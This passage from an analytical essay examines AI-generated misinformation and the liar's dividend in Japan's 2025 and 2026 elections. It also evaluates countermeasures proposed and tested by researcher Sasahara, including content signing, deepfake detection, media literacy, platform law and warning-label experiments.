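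These figures are worrying, but they measure belief rather than votes, and someone may believe a falsehood about a party they would never have supported. None of these studies compared the votes of people who saw the falsehoods with those of similar people who didn't, which would be necessary to show an effect on the result. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that commentators have overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes, since the large effects predicted for 2024 did not appear and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their evidence predates both Japanese campaigns, so it gives reason to doubt that there were effects on votes in 2025 and 2026 but doesn't prove there were none.

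Ogasawara's result also suggests a different problem from the liar's dividend. If most people who encounter a falsehood believe it, they are mainly too credulous, whereas the liar's dividend depends on people doubting too much. The same voter can do both by believing whatever favors one side and dismissing the rest as fake.

The Decoder does report one case of misplaced doubt. A candidate posted genuine footage of a large crowd at his rally, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled it AI-generated. The Decoder calls this the liar's dividend and compares it with Donald Trump's claim that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally were AI fakes. Trump's claim fits Chesney and Citron's definition, but in the Japanese case Grok made the error, and The Decoder identifies no liar who benefited. The case is closer to the Izumo one, except that a chatbot can mislabel footage in seconds.

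Attacks on sources may do more to spread doubt than claims about particular videos. The University of Tokyo's *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), a study for the communications ministry, examined 3.36 million posts on X from October and November 2025. The most common technique in posts related to misinformation was to discredit the source, and the researchers worry that such attacks prepare people to reject even correct information. Sasahara describes a similar danger, but this one doesn't require AI. However, the researchers collected the posts with keywords about false information, which people often use when accusing others of spreading it, so accusations are probably less common on X as a whole.

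Sasahara's researchmap list shows no comment during either campaign. It has no entry between 26 May and 3 September 2025, and its latest entry is the Nippon TV programme of 11 January 2026. His warnings about the liar's dividend and democracy are therefore general ones from 2024 and do not assess these elections.

### Is Japan protected?

Maiko Ichihara and Tetsuro Kobayashi, professors at Hitotsubashi and Waseda universities, offered a more reassuring view in a Japan Times article published the day the Defence Ministry gave its judgement on the Izumo video. According to a summary by Hitotsubashi University, they argue that Japan has an "accidental resilience" to disinformation. The language barrier helps, but it matters more that Japanese people tend to be sceptical of what they read online, trust the mainstream media and take little interest in politics. They don't expect this resilience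 to last without effort, and call for more education in judging information.

The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Final Chapter*, which closes a report on disinformation and democracy, gives figures on trust from the SmartNews Media Research Institute, where Sasahara has been a visiting researcher since January 2024. About 67% of liberals and 69% of conservatives in Japan trusted the media. This similarity matters for the liar's dividend, because a politician who blames a hostile press is less likely to be believed when both sides trust it. Trust differed much more by age, at 81% among people over 60, 71% among those aged 40 to 59, and 56% among those under 39. These figures predate both elections and may no longer hold.

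Scepticism about the internet looks like a weaker defence. The Japan News' *In Japan, social media facilitates spread of radical, dubious claims* (2025) reports a Yomiuri poll, taken before the upper house election, in which many voters distrusted election information on social media. Yet less than a year later, most people in Ogasawara's survey who had encountered a falsehood believed it. People can distrust social media in general and still believe individual posts, particularly if they don't check them. The Institute of Geoeconomics cites a survey in which only 26.1% of Japanese respondents said they tried to verify information they doubted, compared with 50% of Americans and 38.2% of Britons.

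Low interest in politics also protects people only while they avoid political content. In *Elections and Social Media*, Shibuya (2025) describes social media as a major channel for political information in Japan, with substantial influence during elections.

Two of the habits that Ichihara and Kobayashi describe have opposite effects on the liar's dividend. Trust in mainstream media reduces it, since a trusted broadcaster can vouch for a genuine recording when a politician calls it fake. Scepticism about online material makes people less likely to believe a fabricated video, but also quicker to dismiss a real one that a bystander has posted. A young voter who is sceptical of online material but does not trust mainstream media has the least protection, because there may be nobody they would believe about whether a video is real.

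## The countermeasures Sasahara proposes and tests

Sasahara ends his Keio comment with four remedies: technology that guarantees a digital file is authentic, technology that detects AI-made content, stronger media literacy education, and laws suited to the present. He describes them briefly and doesn't rank them. Each addresses a different part of the problem.

### Proof, detection and education

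To prove where a file came from, a camera or publisher computes a short digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has changed even one pixel. Signing should help most against the liar's dividend, because a politician can't easily dismiss footage that a broadcaster's camera has signed. It helps less with anonymous material. Whoever filmed the Izumo from a drone had good reason not to sign the video, and most bystanders' footage is unsigned too, so a missing signature doesn't show whether a video is fake.

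A signature also doesn't cover the caption, so the old tsunami footage on TikTok, which was genuine, could have passed the check. Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University discusses Originator Profile, a technology that shows where online information comes from, in *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social change brought about by the coexistence of people and AI"), an essay for a communications ministry journal. Kurihara argues that the technology can't solve the more basic problem that human minds are better suited to physical objects than to information.

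Detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the file. A detector is usually a model trained on real and synthetic examples to pick out traces that AI generators leave. The National Institute of Informatics (NII), where Sasahara is a visiting professor, featured its own automatic detector in the September 2023 issue of *NII Today*. Sasahara has also worked on text, and in July 2025 he and Piyush Ghasiya presented a poster on linguistic patterns in AI-generated fake news.

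New generators leave new traces, so detectors need constant retraining. Even a good detector makes many mistakes when fakes are rare. Suppose 2% of a million videos are AI-made, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the real ones. It will flag 19,000 AI-made videos and 49,000 real ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Each false alarm gives people a reason to dismiss real footage, as Grok's mistake about the campaign rally did. A perfect detector would still show only that AI made a video, not that its content is false.

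Media literacy education can help with hoaxes that involve no AI, such as the false rescue appeals after the Noto earthquake. But *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Emma Hoes and colleagues, which found that common measures, including media literacy tips, reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Such lessons could make matters worse for someone who already distrusts everything online.

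### Japan's platform law

Japan's main law on large platforms is the Information Distribution Platform Act, which took effect on 1 April 2025. The Keio comment does not mention it or any other statute. The communications ministry decides which platforms the Act covers, and first designated services run by Google, Meta, TikTok, X and LY Corporation, the owner of LINE and Yahoo! Japan. These companies must take requests to remove posts, have qualified people review them, and normally tell the person who made the request their decision within seven days. They must also publish their removal standards and report on how they apply them.

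The removal procedure is for people whose rights a post has violated, for example by defaming them. A politician could plausibly use it today against a video like the fake Kishida one, which appeared before the Act took effect. A false report of an earthquake, however, usually violates no particular person's rights, and the Act doesn't require platforms to delete a post just because it is untrue. This limit protects free expression, which Sasahara also wants to preserve, but it leaves most of the falsehoods he worries about to the platforms' own rules. The Act also does little about the economic side of the problem, because it doesn't stop anyone from earning money from views. The procedure is also slow, since seven days is more than half of a lower house election campaign.

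### The K Program

Sasahara's largest practical work on countermeasures is through the K Program, a government scheme that funds technologies important to economic security. *Japan advances technologies to combat disinformation* (Inquirer Technology, 2025), a Jiji Press report, describes a consortium of nine companies and academic institutions led by Fujitsu and NII. The consortium wants to combine several tools into one system for judging whether information is false and how much harm it does.

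NII develops the detection technology, including a tool that estimates which parts of a file were falsified and how. Fujitsu is building a large language model specialised in countering disinformation. The Institute of Science Tokyo plans to measure the impact of false information, partly by mapping the users and communities that spread it. NII's Junichi Yamagishi told Jiji that the system must combine many kinds of data and not rely on deepfake analysis alone. This makes sense because many hoaxes use real footage or plain text.

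A map of who reposts a falsehood helps to show how many people saw it, but not how much it changed their minds. Allen, Watts and Rand needed experiments to estimate that in their vaccine study. A falsehood that reaches a million people who already believe it may change fewer minds than one that reaches ten thousand who are undecided.

Some of this mapping has begun. In late 2025 Sasahara announced on Bluesky that a network science conference had accepted a poster he co-authored with six others. The poster measures "cascades" on X, the chains of reposts that start from a single post, during the election for governor of Hyogo. Two of his co-authors, Genta Toya and Bruno Toshio Sugano, appear under the K Program on the Computational Social Science Lab's *People* page, so the poster probably belongs to the project. He also announced a talk on the K Program at CYDEF 2025, a cyber defence conference.

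The consortium planned to have its system in practical use by the end of March 2026. In *Can Disinformation Be Prevented?* (2026), a panel discussion Fujitsu published that June, the company still described its work as moving towards use in society, which suggests the system was not yet in general use. The consortium has reported neither an error rate for the combined system nor any measured reduction in harm.

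### Do corrections backfire?

Jiji warns that when such a system identifies a video as a deepfake, people whose convictions conflict with that finding may reject it and believe the video more strongly, which psychologists call the backfire effect. Jiji doesn't attribute this warning to Sasahara, but follows it with his advice that the developers find effective ways to present accurate information and draw on research into how users perceive it. In the Keio comment he makes a milder claim, that it is difficult to counter a conspiracy theory like QAnon with a single fact, which can be true even if the correction doesn't strengthen anyone's belief.

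The backfire effect became famous through a 2010 study by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none reliably triggered the effect. Most people moved at least a little towards the facts, even when the facts conflicted with their politics. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that backfire seems to be rare, and that a more common problem is that the benefit of a correction fades.

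These studies mostly tested written corrections of factual claims, so a verdict on a video might work differently. Still, there is little reason in the evidence to withhold a correction for fear that it will backfire. Sasahara's advice about presentation is good whether or not corrections backfire, because a correction achieves little if people overlook it or soon forget it.

### Warning labels

A warning label is one way to present such a verdict, and Sasahara's group has tested when and how often to show one. In July 2025, Jiayu Chen, Sugano, Tasuku Igarashi and Sasahara presented a poster called "When and How Often? Effects of Warning Labels on Dubious Video Sharing". That September, Sasahara and Chen gave a talk on the timing, frequency and "unintended consequences" of labels for deepfakes. The Institute of Science Tokyo database lists both but gives no numbers or results.

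A label shown after a video reaches viewers who have already formed an impression, while one at the share button reaches them as they decide whether to share. Frequent labels may catch more falsehoods, but people may also stop noticing them. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), based on a sample of 400 X users in Japan, also argues for a prompt at the moment of sharing over a later refutation.

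The entries for Sasahara's experiments lack numbers. The University of Tokyo study of March 2026 has them, but it tested the form of the label rather than its timing. Shibuya's lab took true and false headlines from fact-checkers and turned them into short videos with commercial AI tools. It recruited 6,722 social media users in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia, and analysed the answers of 5,443. One group saw a small "AI-generated" label in the corner of the video, like the ones platforms use. A second saw a prominent message before and after the video, and a third saw no warning. Everyone then rated the video's accuracy on a seven-point scale.

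The message lowered the accuracy ratings, but the small label did not change them significantly. Neither made people better at telling true videos from false ones. The label made participants 2.18 percentage points more likely to choose the middle of the scale, but the researchers don't know whether they were thinking carefully or avoiding a decision. When participants explained their ratings, only 33 of 7,580 answers mentioned a label or message, and nine of those came from the group that had seen neither.

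Either warning was unlikely to help people tell true videos from false ones, because AI had made all of them. Such a warning could at most make people more suspicious of everything, as the prominent message did. On a real platform, an AI label helps people judge truth only to the extent that AI-made posts are false more often than others.

Labelling may even mislead people. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which labelling science posts as AI-generated made false ones seem more credible and correct ones less so. Dilrukshi Gamage, a former postdoctoral researcher in Sasahara's lab, led *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), a study that tested ten label designs on 911 people. The labels made participants more likely to believe that AI had produced the content, but did not significantly change whether they would like, comment on or share it. Tubefilter's *TikTok’s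 AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes another 2025 study with a similar result for engagement.

Labels that call a post false have worked better. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter scrolled through eight posts, half of them false. Warnings lowered trust in the false posts, whether the warnings came from the platform, other users, an AI tool or fact-checkers. *Warning Labels on False Cancer Cure Claims Cut Sharing in 1,051-Person Trial* (2026) reports that warnings also reduced sharing. But someone has to establish that a post is false before it can be labeled, which is often impossible in the first hours after an earthquake. A platform can add an AI label much sooner, but knowing whether AI made a post is less useful than knowing whether the post is false.

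The important detail in Sasahara's experiments is therefore what the labels told viewers about the "dubious" videos. Good timing can get a warning noticed, but if the warning carries no information about whether a video is true, noticing it will probably just make viewers more suspicious.

### AI as an aid to trust

Sasahara's newest project, "Trust-Oriented Social AI Design for Overcoming an Uncertain Society", uses AI as part of the remedy. The Japan Science and Technology Agency outlines it on its page *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System*. Sasahara directs the project from October 2025 to March 2031, with Igarashi of Nagoya University and Isao Echizen of NII as collaborators. It follows a project against "infodemics" (floods of unreliable information) that Echizen led and Sasahara joined.

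The central idea is "trust readiness", which the AI is supposed to estimate and adjust so that people and machines can build trust together. JST's outline doesn't define the term or explain how the adjustment would work. In a Bluesky post about the project's first meeting, Sasahara wrote that he had introduced the concept and wondered how to develop it and turn it into technology.

To be useful, the system would have to raise people's trust in reliable information and lower their trust in the rest, so it must first be able to distinguish the two. Raising trust in everything would help liars, and lowering it would repeat the failure of the prominent message in the University of Tokyo study. Whoever controls the system could also use it to make a falsehood more persuasive, so the project will need to show that users can see what the system is doing to them and refuse it.

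In October 2025, the month the project began, Sasahara gave a symposium talk titled "XFinch Experiment: How Can We Leverage AI Tools on Social Media?" The database lists the title but not the experiment's design or results. The talk fits his long-standing interest in changing what people encounter online. In 2020 he and Masaki Sugimori presented an experiment that rebuilt users' timelines to weaken echo chambers. His list of talks also includes one at Stanford in 2023 on breaking echo chambers with a sound-based "nudge", a gentle prompt that leaves people free to choose.

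Sasahara's echo chamber model suggests that an AI tool could help by showing users reasonable opposing views that are not too far from their own. Users in the model ignore messages too far from their opinions, so filling their feeds with the strongest opposing views would achieve nothing and might lead them to unfollow the people who hold those views. Real people are less predictable, so the tool would need a trial on an actual platform, with a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same.

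His recent titles also suggest that he doesn't expect a complete cure. On 19 December 2025 he gave a University of Tokyo guest lecture titled *How We Could 'Contend' with Fake News?* (the announcement gives the year as 2026, but the lecture series is from 2025). In January 2026 he published a book on deepfakes with Echizen, Yamagishi and others. Its subtitle translates roughly as "Towards Living with Generative AI", whereas his own 2023 book had "shock" in its title.
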